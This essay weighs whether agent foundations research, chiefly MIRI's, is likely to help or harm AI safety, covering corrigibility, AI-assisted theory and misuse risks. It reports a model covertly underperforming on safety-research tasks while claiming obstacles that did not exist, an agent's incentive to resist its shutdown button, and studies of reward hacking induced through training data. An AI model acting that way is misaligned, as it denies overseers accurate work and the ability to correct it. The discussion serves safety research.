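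People disagree about whether this was bad. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. It mainly criticizes hands-on alignment research and is much less critical of agent foundations.

Some readers of the essay rejected the premise that the world is worse off. One said that many people are glad Anthropic exists, because another company would otherwise have reached the same capabilities and done less alignment work. Another thought that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it, in which case the movement may not have had a better option. A third argued that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment hadn't made the situation significantly worse, but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had.

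The simple model gave a side effect 1 point and a theory that gets used 100. For MIRI, those values may be reversed. If it deserves even a small share of the responsibility for DeepMind and OpenAI, that could easily be its most important effect, for better or worse, and its theorems would matter little by comparison.

However, it's doubtful that agent foundations was responsible for the introduction. Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, made technical research its main focus only in 2013. Before that, it mostly wrote about AI for the public, built relationships with intellectuals and ran its conference. The introduction could have happened without any theorems, but not without the conference. The episode is a warning about movement-building, and it applies to agent foundations only to the extent that the theory brought the movement prestige or recruits.

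### A concept that travelled

Corrigibility is an idea from MIRI's papers that has influenced how AI companies think. A corrigible AI system lets its developers correct it, including by changing its goals or shutting it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem of building such a system in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*.

Imagine an agent with a shutdown button. It has one measure of success for normal operation, U_N, and another for after somebody presses the button, U_S, which rewards it for switching itself off. If it expects to score higher in normal operation, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects to score higher after shutdown, it has a reason to make them press it. One proposed repair compensates the agent for the difference:

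- Button not pressed: U = U_N
- Button pressed: U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

(E stands for the expected value, given what the agent has done so far.) The expected score is now the same in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with people's choice. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. When it builds another agent to help it, it will leave the button out if that saves a little effort. Soares and his co-authors did not find a design that met all their requirements.

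Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted the aim but not the formula. Anthropic's constitution, the 2026 document describing how its model Claude should behave, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, but allows it to object openly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, told models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. Both companies describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train the model towards it, rather than writing down a utility function with a compensating term.

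This is the best candidate for a success of agent foundations. Dewey noted in 2017 that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was already publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify human values, and that Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work, while the more abstract parts of MIRI's agenda had attracted few advocates. But engineers would surely have thought of wanting a working off switch without MIRI. The theorists added a name for the idea and an argument that a capable agent might, by default, resist being switched off, even without malice.

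If those documents really change how widely used models behave, the effect is large, and most people in AI safety would call it good. Some disagree because an AI that never resists correction is also useful to a bad person who gains control of it.

### Warnings as training data

This work may also have influenced AI unintentionally, through training data. Language models learn from text that includes decades of essays and stories about AI systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. People in MIRI's circle wrote many of these essays and stories. If a model learns from them what AI systems are like, and also learns that it is one, the warnings could help to produce the behaviour they describe.

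*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, provides some support for this. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training through a trick instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model on generated documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of reward hacking but didn't show how to do it. The model became more inclined to reward hack. Further ordinary training removed the most serious misbehaviour.

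In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Training the models afterwards to act as helpful assistants weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

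These models are small by current standards, and choosing a bad option in a test scenario isn't the same as doing damage. The researchers also added far more of this writing than training data normally contains. So the experiments show that such writing can affect how models behave, but not how much harm, if any, it has done. Nobody has separated the effect of AI safety writers from that of novelists, film-makers and journalists, who have described murderous machines for much longer. Formal work on logical uncertainty must account for a tiny part of the effect, since it contains hardly any stories about what AI systems do.

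On this evidence, frightening stories seem to have a harmful effect, but the same results suggest that adding better stories could easily remedy it. The warnings also persuaded some people to work on safety. An experiment on training data doesn't measure that benefit, but any estimate of the writing's overall effect would have to include it.

### Hardy's harmless mathematics

People have been wrong before about which theories would have no practical use. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. He took comfort in this during wartime. He also believed that no discovery of his own had made, or was likely to make, any difference to the world "for good or ill", so unlike some admirers of harmless research, he accepted that his work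 would do no good either.

Hardy's timing was terrible. Around Christmas 1938, before his book came out, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's E = mc² to work out how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Less than five years after the book came out, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Relativity played a smaller part in the bomb than people often think, because its designers relied mostly on measurements of how neutrons and nuclei behave. But relativity did help physicists understand nuclear fission once they had found it.

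Number theory took longer. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, an encryption method in which anyone can lock a message with the product of two large prime numbers, but only someone who knows the primes can unlock it. The method relies on a theorem Euler proved in the 18th century. The United States later restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. This type of encryption has protected bank payments and dissidents, but ransomware gangs use it too. Most people would say it has done more good than harm, but Euler could hardly have estimated either.

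Hardy's mistake is famous because both of his examples turned out to be so wrong. Plenty of the number theory of 1940 still has no application, but people rarely retell those cases, so we can't use the precedent to estimate p. It is still a reason not to treat p as zero just because no use is in sight, and not to assume that any eventual use will be as harmless as the theory.

People took two centuries to apply number theory and more than 30 years to apply relativity. MIRI's leaders expected advanced AI to arrive much sooner than that, which is why they let their theorists go. For agent foundations to matter to the first such systems, people would have to apply its theorems far faster than they did in Hardy's examples, unless AI systems can do that work themselves.

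## Could AI systems that do research put the theory to use?

People may not finish agent foundations in time for it to matter, but AI systems that do research might finish it for them. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, used this possibility to defend theories with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades" through human effort alone. His argument goes roughly like this:

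1. AI systems will at some point do alignment research, with people or on their own.
2. Somebody has to decide what they work on.
3. People can direct them only towards research that someone understands well enough to describe. Everything else depends on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing.
4. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory gives people something to describe, and the better they understand it, the better they can direct the AI.
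5. So theoretical work can affect how people build AI even if advanced AI arrives long before they could have finished the theory themselves.

Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations, because interpretability and some other kinds of safety research are more likely to be used soon anyway. If he is right, the theory's limited use so far is weaker evidence about p than it seems, because people had to do nearly all the work themselves.

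It is less clear how much of a head start today's theorists can give AI systems. A weak system couldn't finish the theory, while a very strong one might reconstruct all the existing work in an afternoon. One reader asked whether some ideas would take so much superintelligence to complete that the human contribution would be negligible. Another compared the theory with research on ageing, where people spend decades collecting data about slow processes. An AI can't speed up that data collection, but it can redo a derivation. Theorists can mainly pass on the questions they wanted to answer and the reasons their earlier attempts failed.

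The plan also relies on the AI to cooperate. A commenter called it a fallacy to assume that an AI able to help massively with alignment would have little agency. Someone else replied that the AI systems of the time fit that description. It is awkward to use an AI that nobody fully trusts to work out how to make AI trustworthy, especially in a field where people struggle to check the results.

### Who would assign the work?

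Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that a company's AI researchers will pursue a theory only if the company's leaders choose it, or if the leaders defer to AI agents that choose it. If the leaders don't respect the theory, he argued, the work on it will probably be wasted. He concluded that theorists should concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also expected a period when companies hire experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and thought they would be less likely to hire people without recognised credentials or good relations with the industry. This would put agent foundations at a disadvantage, because few machine learning researchers have championed it.

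John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, thought the leaders of AI companies would hardly matter because theorists could run the models themselves. In his view, no company was far ahead of the others, and the public could usually buy access to nearly the best models. He concluded that theorists should learn how best to use AI systems that do research, and that this mattered more than winning over executives.

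Lucas Teixeira objected that the AI companies control most of the computing power. He expected that once AI can automate research, they would use more of that power on their own projects than they sell, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Finishing the theory sooner doesn't help if someone builds a catastrophic AI first. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power, and outsiders need only one of them to sell access. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

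Thane Ruthenis then explained how companies might all restrict access at once. They might stop selling their best models at about the same level of ability, for example when the models became so useful for cyberattacks that selling them risked lawsuits. Or they might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress was accelerating by then, a 90-day delay could mean a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

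So far, Wentworth seems to be right about computing power, at least for mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and the newsletter thezvi, in *AI #189*, put the average budget at three hours of high-end computing per problem. Access to models and computing power may be harder to get, and even a well-connected group like the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on understanding neural networks, doesn't take it for granted. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016, returned to run ARC in August 2026. He writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the centre is hiring an "automation lead" whose duties include securing this access.

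### A tenfold discount

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agreed with Nesov that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he estimated, without giving a calculation, that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. His main reason was that if advanced AI is a few months or years away, theory takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. That is a reason to do other work first, but it doesn't lower p or q. If the whole factor of ten did apply to p, it would cut a 20% chance of use to 2%.

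Segerie's other objection is about q. If current agent foundations research is misguided, giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps on research methods or how to verify results. The worry has some merit, because thousands of copies of a model could start from the same flawed prompt, whereas human students tend to explore other ideas and disagree with their teachers. But a capable AI might find the flaw within hours. Which is more likely depends on how good AI systems are at judging a theory, as opposed to extending it.

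Segerie also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on slow theoretical work naturally look for reasons it still matters. That suspicion is a good reason to test the argument against what AI systems can do now.

### Proofs are no longer the bottleneck

AI systems now prove famous conjectures, and computers can check every step of the proofs. If agent foundations lacked only proofs, it would probably advance very quickly.

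But the theory also lacks agreed definitions. In the classical picture of mathematics that Altair describes in *Agent foundations*, people derive theorems from axioms, and neither has to reflect reality. A theory of agents does have to reflect reality, or it won't help anyone build a safe agent. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the argument from Löb's theorem is easy to check, but it is hard to decide what "if I take the ten" should mean for an agent that can work out what it is going to do. Many definitions could lead to correct theorems, and a proof checker can't determine which of them fits the AI systems that people will build.

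Some theoretical research has a clearer target. ARC wants to explain a trained network's behaviour well enough to predict it with less computation than running the network many times. Christiano says ARC has a fairly precise sense of what counts as an explanation, so it is obvious that nobody there has found one yet, even for the simplest networks. People could measure an AI system's attempts against that standard. Most of agent foundations has no such standard, so somebody would have to judge whether a new definition was an improvement.

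### Judging which research is worthwhile

Testing this kind of judgement is difficult because there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored one at least two points above the other. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

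Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in the same discussions, agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The rest did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The gap between people and AI may be smaller than it looks. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did far worse than guessing on the other 18. On those 18, the models seem to have favoured whichever proposal stuck more closely to the question, although they were told not to. The human standard also took some effort to produce, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before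 their discussions.

*TASTE* covers only empirical research, such as ways to monitor an AI that might be working against its developers. To make a version for agent foundations, someone would first have to choose the judges. The field's theorists would presumably rate its proposals higher than the reviewers of MIRI's papers did in 2016, and a model trained to match either group would learn that group's opinion of the field. Jurkovic's point about credibility therefore still applies when a company lets its AI choose the research, because the company has to train the AI on somebody's preferences.

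AI does much better when someone else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent did the programming for every model, so that the test wouldn't reward coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 came first. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. Each problem also came with a score to improve, and the search for the right concept of an agent has no such score.

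*TastyBench* (2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, from tactical taste. *TASTE* mostly tests strategic taste, while *TasteVal* tests something closer to tactical taste. On the current evidence, AI systems could do a lot with agent foundations if a good theorist told them exactly what to work on, and much less if nobody did. This supports Nesov's claim that human direction will be valuable, though only if the humans choose good problems.

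Other recent tests also show weaknesses in less clearly defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

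### When the AI holds back

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, did less work on tasks that looked like safety research. OpenAI's researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation to make each task look like either safety research or research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In ordinary use it had also abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist.

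According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two kinds of task.

These were coding tasks, and a problem about logical uncertainty may not look suspicious to a model. If a model did hold back on theoretical work, it would be hard for people to notice. A proof checker would catch an unfinished proof, but it wouldn't detect that the model had quietly replaced a difficult definition with an easier one.

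### What theorists say about using AI

Theorists described their experience in a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One wrote that a colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once a day on average. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known results relevant to the problem. They often wrote useful code, and occasionally they combined a few known results into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything new they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

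Later in the discussion, someone asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were different. The answer was that they were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too early to judge them on new theory. This is one small team's impression, and both models already have successors.

Other researchers report getting more help from AI. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026, reposted on LessWrong.ru) studies how people can end up with bad outcomes in games with their own future selves. The researcher who wrote it, mentored by Richard Ngo, acknowledges substantial AI assistance with the mathematics.

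ARC's researchers also use AI extensively, and Christiano wants to automate their work as quickly as possible. But he warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that aims at short-term performance, which would leave people as the bottleneck. Even very competent systems might struggle to split a hard problem into parts that they can work on simultaneously, and people might not understand an AI's solution quickly enough to rely on it. This is partly why he thinks people should do some of the conceptual work in advance. Nesov also wanted theory ready in advance, but for nearly the opposite reason, that AI might be able to complete it.

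### What a higher chance of use does

For AI systems to put today's theory to use, they have to be good enough to complete it, somebody has to assign it to them, they have to finish in time, and developers have to act on the result. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. In some of those cases, the AI systems would have developed the same theory without a human head start, so today's work deserves no credit. If that is true half of the time, about 3% is left. Adding this to the 2% chance of use in the earlier examples raises p to about 5%.

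These numbers are illustrative, but 5% isn't absurdly high. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and agent foundations is further from practice.

The table gives the expected value and the backfire probability in the simple model when good use is worth 100, bad use is worth −100, and there are no side effects.

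| Chance of good if used (q) | Expected value at p = 0.02 | Expected value at p = 0.05 | Backfire probability at p = 0.02 | Backfire probability at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.2% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The higher p is, the more a mistake about q changes the expected value. Misjudging q by 10 percentage points changes it by 0.4 at p = 0.02 and by 1 at p = 0.05. Using Nesov's argument to defend agent foundations therefore weakens the argument from distance, because if AI can bring the theory into use within a few years, distance from practice no longer offers much protection against harm.

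The value of q may also depend on how the theory comes into use. If Jurkovic is right, company leaders will choose which theories their AI systems complete, and the companies building the most capable AI will get the results first. If Wentworth is right, anyone who can pay for a good model could complete the theory, whether or not they care about safety.

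## If the theory were used, would it help or harm?

q is the chance that agent foundations does good if it succeeds and developers act on its results. The main reason to expect it to do good is that people may be able to build a powerful AI without understanding it, but may not be able to choose its goals reliably without that understanding.

### Building without understanding

MIRI made this case in a 2018 account of its strategy, published under Nate Soares's name. Evolution produced human intelligence by favouring whatever reproduced best, without any concept of a goal. But humans didn't adopt reproduction as their aim. They like ice cream, and they invented birth control. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its numbers, might likewise produce a very capable system that pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. Soares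 thought that to prevent this, researchers would need to understand much better what it means to "aim" a system at something. He admitted that he had to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when he tried to explain the word himself.

MIRI called the remedy "deconfusion". Its example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can think about clearly because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, a conversation with a theorist MIRI supported, Petillo likewise complains that without precise terms, arguments about whether an AI has goals come down to conflicting intuitions.

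If developers don't need the theory to make AI capable but do need it to make AI safe, q should be high. Companies have built very capable AI agents without using the theory, which supports the first condition. The second is unproven, but if ordinary training turned out to be enough for safety, the theory would mostly be unnecessary rather than harmful.

### Soares's argument about time

Soares later added an argument about serial time, the years that some research takes no matter how many people work on it. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four blocks that each take 25 consecutive years.

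If advanced AI is 26 years away and work on all four blocks starts now, they finish with a year to spare. If a project then completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AI two years closer, the four blocks still take 25 years and only 24 remain. The project has doomed everyone, even though it finished nine-tenths of the research.

Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of current models is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while finding the right concepts is mostly serial, with each step depending on the last. He points out that scientists often build a field around slightly wrong ideas, and that sometimes only a new generation, who learned those ideas but aren't attached to them, can find better ones. He therefore doesn't accept that a project is good on net just because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

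Commenters found several gaps in this argument. One wanted the same model applied to building AI. If that work also has a serial part, researchers who speed up only the parallel part may hardly bring AI forward. Another doubted that alignment needs a comprehensive theory. Rough practical methods might be enough to align AI at about the human level, which could then help align its successors. A third noted that people may have to do some of the parallel research to find out which serial problems are worth spending 25 years on.

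The toy model mainly concerns how much good the theory would do, and is less informative about q. Theory that advances capabilities also does surprisingly badly in the model. If a breakthrough cuts one of the four blocks from 25 years to 20 but brings AI two years closer, the other three blocks will still be unfinished when AI arrives.

Soares did consider theory of this kind. He wrote that some niche research in the style of agent foundations might advance capabilities too, and that he felt much more positive about it than about other alignment work with the same drawback. He guessed that it wouldn't succeed, but he thought its expected value was positive and wanted more people to try. Besides its contribution to the serial work, he gave three reasons:

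- If the theory succeeded so far beyond his expectations that it boosted capabilities, it would probably also solve a significant part of a central alignment problem, which is what happens to an AI's goals as its abilities extend to new situations.
- Theorists aren't in the habit of publishing record-breaking machine learning results.
- Mainstream researchers are paying attention to other things, so they would be less likely to rush to use a breakthrough that leaked out.

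The last reason repeats the argument from distance and has the same weakness. The first reason is much better because it links the danger of success to its benefit. Still, Soares said theorists should avoid publishing large advances that seem especially likely to bring AI closer. He also warned that when unusual research speeds AI up, it may do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

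### MIRI stops publishing by default

In its 2018 strategy, MIRI also announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. One reason it gave for keeping results private was that a successful theory might help people build more powerful AI.

MIRI explained the risk with two pieces of mathematics. The first was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so small errors build up in long calculations. Interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper bound at each step, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so its discovery could hardly have sped up AI. If alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI thought it should spread the results as widely as possible.

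Probability theory alone isn't enough to sort pictures of cats, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI found it quite plausible that the concepts needed for alignment would be similar, but it was much less sure that publishing them would do good.

This possibility matters less if advanced AI is close, as MIRI acknowledged, because new concepts take time to change how people build things. That is somewhat reassuring now, but less so because AI systems can do research. An AI that can quickly finish a theory for safety researchers could presumably also look for ways to make money from it.

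The policy shows that the theorists didn't think success would be automatically safe. According to Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Soares reported that researchers, himself included, shied away from new ideas when they hadn't had time to consider how others might use them. They could think more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks from secrecy, which would reduce criticism from outsiders and make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money.

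However, several of MIRI's reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. It was in a hurry, disliked writing papers and thought that few people would benefit from its half-formed ideas. It remarked that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. The policy also covered a newer programme to find an alternative to gradient descent. A working alternative would be far closer to a product than a theorem about uncertainty in mathematics is, so some of the caution may have had little to do with agent foundations. A small chance of a disastrous leak could also justify secrecy even if q were quite high.

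Secrecy can raise q, because MIRI could share a dangerous result only with groups it trusted. It would also lower p, since most developers would never see the result.

### Better theories of agents, better agents

Agent foundations could do harm most directly by helping people build agents that pursue goals more effectively. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that developers want such agents because a user can state a goal and some constraints, then let the AI work out the intermediate steps, which the user often couldn't specify in advance. This freedom also makes the AI risky. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the danger mostly to the combination of goal-directedness with other abilities. For example, a system that can deceive people is more dangerous if it can also keep up a manipulation campaign for months.

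Several problems in agent foundations concern obstacles that a powerful agent would face whatever its goals. For example, an agent that builds a smarter successor needs to know when to trust it. A theorem that explained this could help a careful developer make sure that an AI's good goals survive the upgrade. It could equally help an AI with bad goals, or remove a reason for a careless company to hesitate before letting its system improve itself. Similarly, a solution to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's reasoning about its own choices leads it to take five dollars instead of ten, would improve the agent's decisions but not its goals.

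Theory could also do harm by making AI systems more coherent. A rational planner with an open-ended goal has a reason to seek power, since power helps with nearly any goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an AI that instead acts on a jumble of learned habits triggered by different situations. They think such a system could still be dangerous but may be less prone to extreme power-seeking. If they are right, a theory that helped developers turn the jumble into a consistent planner would remove some protection.

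But theory could also help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on AI that doesn't plan, and on goals with built-in limits, such as "have fun tonight" instead of "maximize pleasure". A good theory of agents might show which limits hold up when a system becomes more capable. So q varies a great deal within the field. Work on corrigibility or limited goals probably has a higher q than work on making an arbitrary agent more consistent, although one may well depend on the other. A commenter on Soares's argument thought that research on goal-directedness was both very dangerous for timelines and necessary for any aligned AI, and did not know what to do about it.

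This danger seems real but fairly small at present. Companies can already make AI more goal-directed by training it on long tasks and rewarding success. A theory would do much harm this way only if it offered something that this training can't easily produce.

### Near misses

Alignment research might also make things worse by nearly succeeding. A "near miss" is an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in some disastrous way. This most worries people who think some futures would be worse than human extinction because they would contain astronomical amounts of suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no direct reason to create creatures that suffer. An AI that cared about minds but misunderstood them might create many creatures that suffer.

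Brian Tomasik gives two examples in Reducing Suffering's *Near Miss*. In one, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI creates whatever people would hate most. In the other, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets the design slightly wrong and produces minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik calls the first a toy example and says the second is also oversimplified.

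Tomasik pictures the risk of a near miss as almost zero with no alignment research, because AI's values would be nowhere near human ones, and as zero with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research makes a near miss more likely depends on which side of the peak the world is on. He doesn't know which side that is, and he isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall. A nearly aligned AI might at least avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate people in agony if that were useful to it.

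Michael St. Jules raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how people weighed it against the suffering that AI safety work might prevent. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that an AI with totally random goals was never a likely outcome. He argued that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, that obvious techniques will get them part of the way, and that alignment research would help with the rest.

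Byrnes compared this to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth a lot of points, some other areas of the board have large negative scores, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. Better aim could be a disaster for a player who would otherwise miss the board. But Byrnes expected developers to hit the board anyway, in which case better aim brings them closer to the bullseye.

St. Jules wasn't convinced that outcomes improve steadily as an AI's values get closer to human ones, even assuming that every attempt gives the AI at least some human values. An AI with more human values might take more interest in creating sentient beings, and its conflicts with other agents might involve more suffering. He thought the appropriate attitude to research on teaching AI human values was complex cluelessness.

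Byrnes found this too pessimistic. He imagined two teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game, one of which reads the rules while the other watches television. He would bet on the first team, even though it might come up with a terrible strategy. He also pointed out that safety researchers can study whether anyone should try to give an AI the full range of human values, and may conclude that nobody should. The two agreed that their main disagreement was about how much technical safety research has a serious downside of this kind, and Byrnes thought most of it didn't.

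Byrnes's claim about hitting the board looks stronger now, because companies train their models on human writing and reward them for following human instructions. That answers the argument for leaving AI with random goals, but not St. Jules's point about the shape of the board. Agent foundations also may not be especially exposed to the problem. MIRI hoped to solve alignment for AI systems that carry out limited tasks, rather than write down everything that people value. Such a system has less of human morality in it to get backwards, and if it is corrigible, people have a chance to notice and fix mistakes.

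### Success in the wrong hands

An AI that reliably does what its operators want is also useful to operators who want to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing goals of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore argue that alignment can make catastrophic misuse more likely.

They don't think this follows from the meaning of "alignment". If an AI took everybody's interests into account, nobody would be left out for it to exploit. An AI could also be aligned enough not to seize power without being obedient enough to help a tyrant. But they distinguish an AI whose goals match its operators' current goals from one whose goals change whenever its operators' goals do. The second kind allows more elaborate misuse. A fully corrigible AI looks a lot like the second kind, so corrigibility could help a tyrant too.

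The same is true of practical methods, the main focus of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. They discuss constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model provides much of the feedback, and note that its developers acknowledged it could make harmful systems easier to train. A theorem needs more work than a training method before anyone can abuse it, but q applies to the case where somebody has already done that work.

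In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) raise an even broader doubt. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, which would make the fall worse, so it would be kinder to refuse. Similarly, a safety measure might prevent small AI failures and so delay the first serious one until AI is powerful enough to make it catastrophic.

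They discuss three replies: safety might improve faster than AI gets more dangerous, people might limit the damage when a failure happens, or the benefits of AI and the lessons of failure might outweigh the harm. They think all three face serious difficulties, partly because safety depends on fallible people and near-perfect reliability is very hard to achieve.

The argument is clever, but it assumes that a serious failure is certain, and much alignment research aims to make that assumption false. It has some force against patches that hide small problems, but less against a theorem showing that a whole class of designs will fail, because such a theorem would be a reason not to build those designs.

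### What range of q is reasonable?

Any alignment work that succeeds, including RLHF, could lead to misuse, near misses or delayed failure. These risks are a reason to doubt that q is close to 1 for anything in AI safety, but not to rank theory below the alternatives.

Some doubts apply especially to agent foundations because it is so general. Its results might apply to every capable agent, including ones that nobody should build, and theorists can't easily predict what others will do with a new concept. AI researchers might also build on a flawed theory. Practical programmes have side effects on AI capabilities too, but their researchers can usually see them sooner.

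MIRI's two analogies give a rough way to quantify the disagreement. Suppose some share of the theory's usable results would help mainly with safety, like interval arithmetic, and the rest would be like probability theory. Each kind has its own chance of doing good if developers use it, and q is the average of those two chances, weighted by each kind's share of the results. The inputs below are illustrative guesses.

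| View | Share like interval arithmetic | Chance of good for those results | Chance of good for the rest | Overall q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 80% | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Middling | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Pessimistic | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The optimist thinks that misuse and near misses are unlikely, and that even results that could be used to improve capabilities would help safety more often than not. The pessimist takes the general doubts seriously and expects companies to get most of the value from any result that makes agents more effective.

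The arguments are therefore consistent with a q between about 0.4 and 0.9. A value somewhat above 0.5 seems most reasonable, because developers have made AI more capable without the theory but have much less reason to be confident that they can make it safe without it. But the range extends below 0.5, so it is debatable whether the expected value is positive.

Nobody has measured q, and corrigibility is the only plausible case of use from which anyone could start.

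## Why might larger impact come with a less certain sign?

People argue far more about whether RLHF has been good for the world than about whether logical induction has, and RLHF has had far more influence on how companies build AI. It is tempting to conclude that impact and sign uncertainty go together, so that researchers who want to make a difference have to accept worse odds of making a good one. But "go together" can mean several things:

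- *Higher stakes*: work that could do more good could also do more harm.
- *Wider use*: work that people are more likely to use is more likely to do harm overall.
- *Worse odds*: work with more impact is less likely to have a good effect, given that it has an effect at all.

The table changes one input of the simple model at a time. The starting point is a programme with a 2% chance of being used (p), a 60% chance of doing good if used (q), and 100 units at stake whether it does good or harm.

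| Programme | Chance of harm overall | Size of the harm, if it happens | Odds of good to harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8% | 100 | 3 to 2 | 0.4 |
| Higher stakes (1,000 units) | 0.8% | 1,000 | 3 to 2 | 4 |
| Wider use (p = 0.2) | 8% | 100 | 3 to 2 | 4 |
| Worse odds (q = 0.45) | 1.1% | 100 | 9 to 11 | −0.2 |

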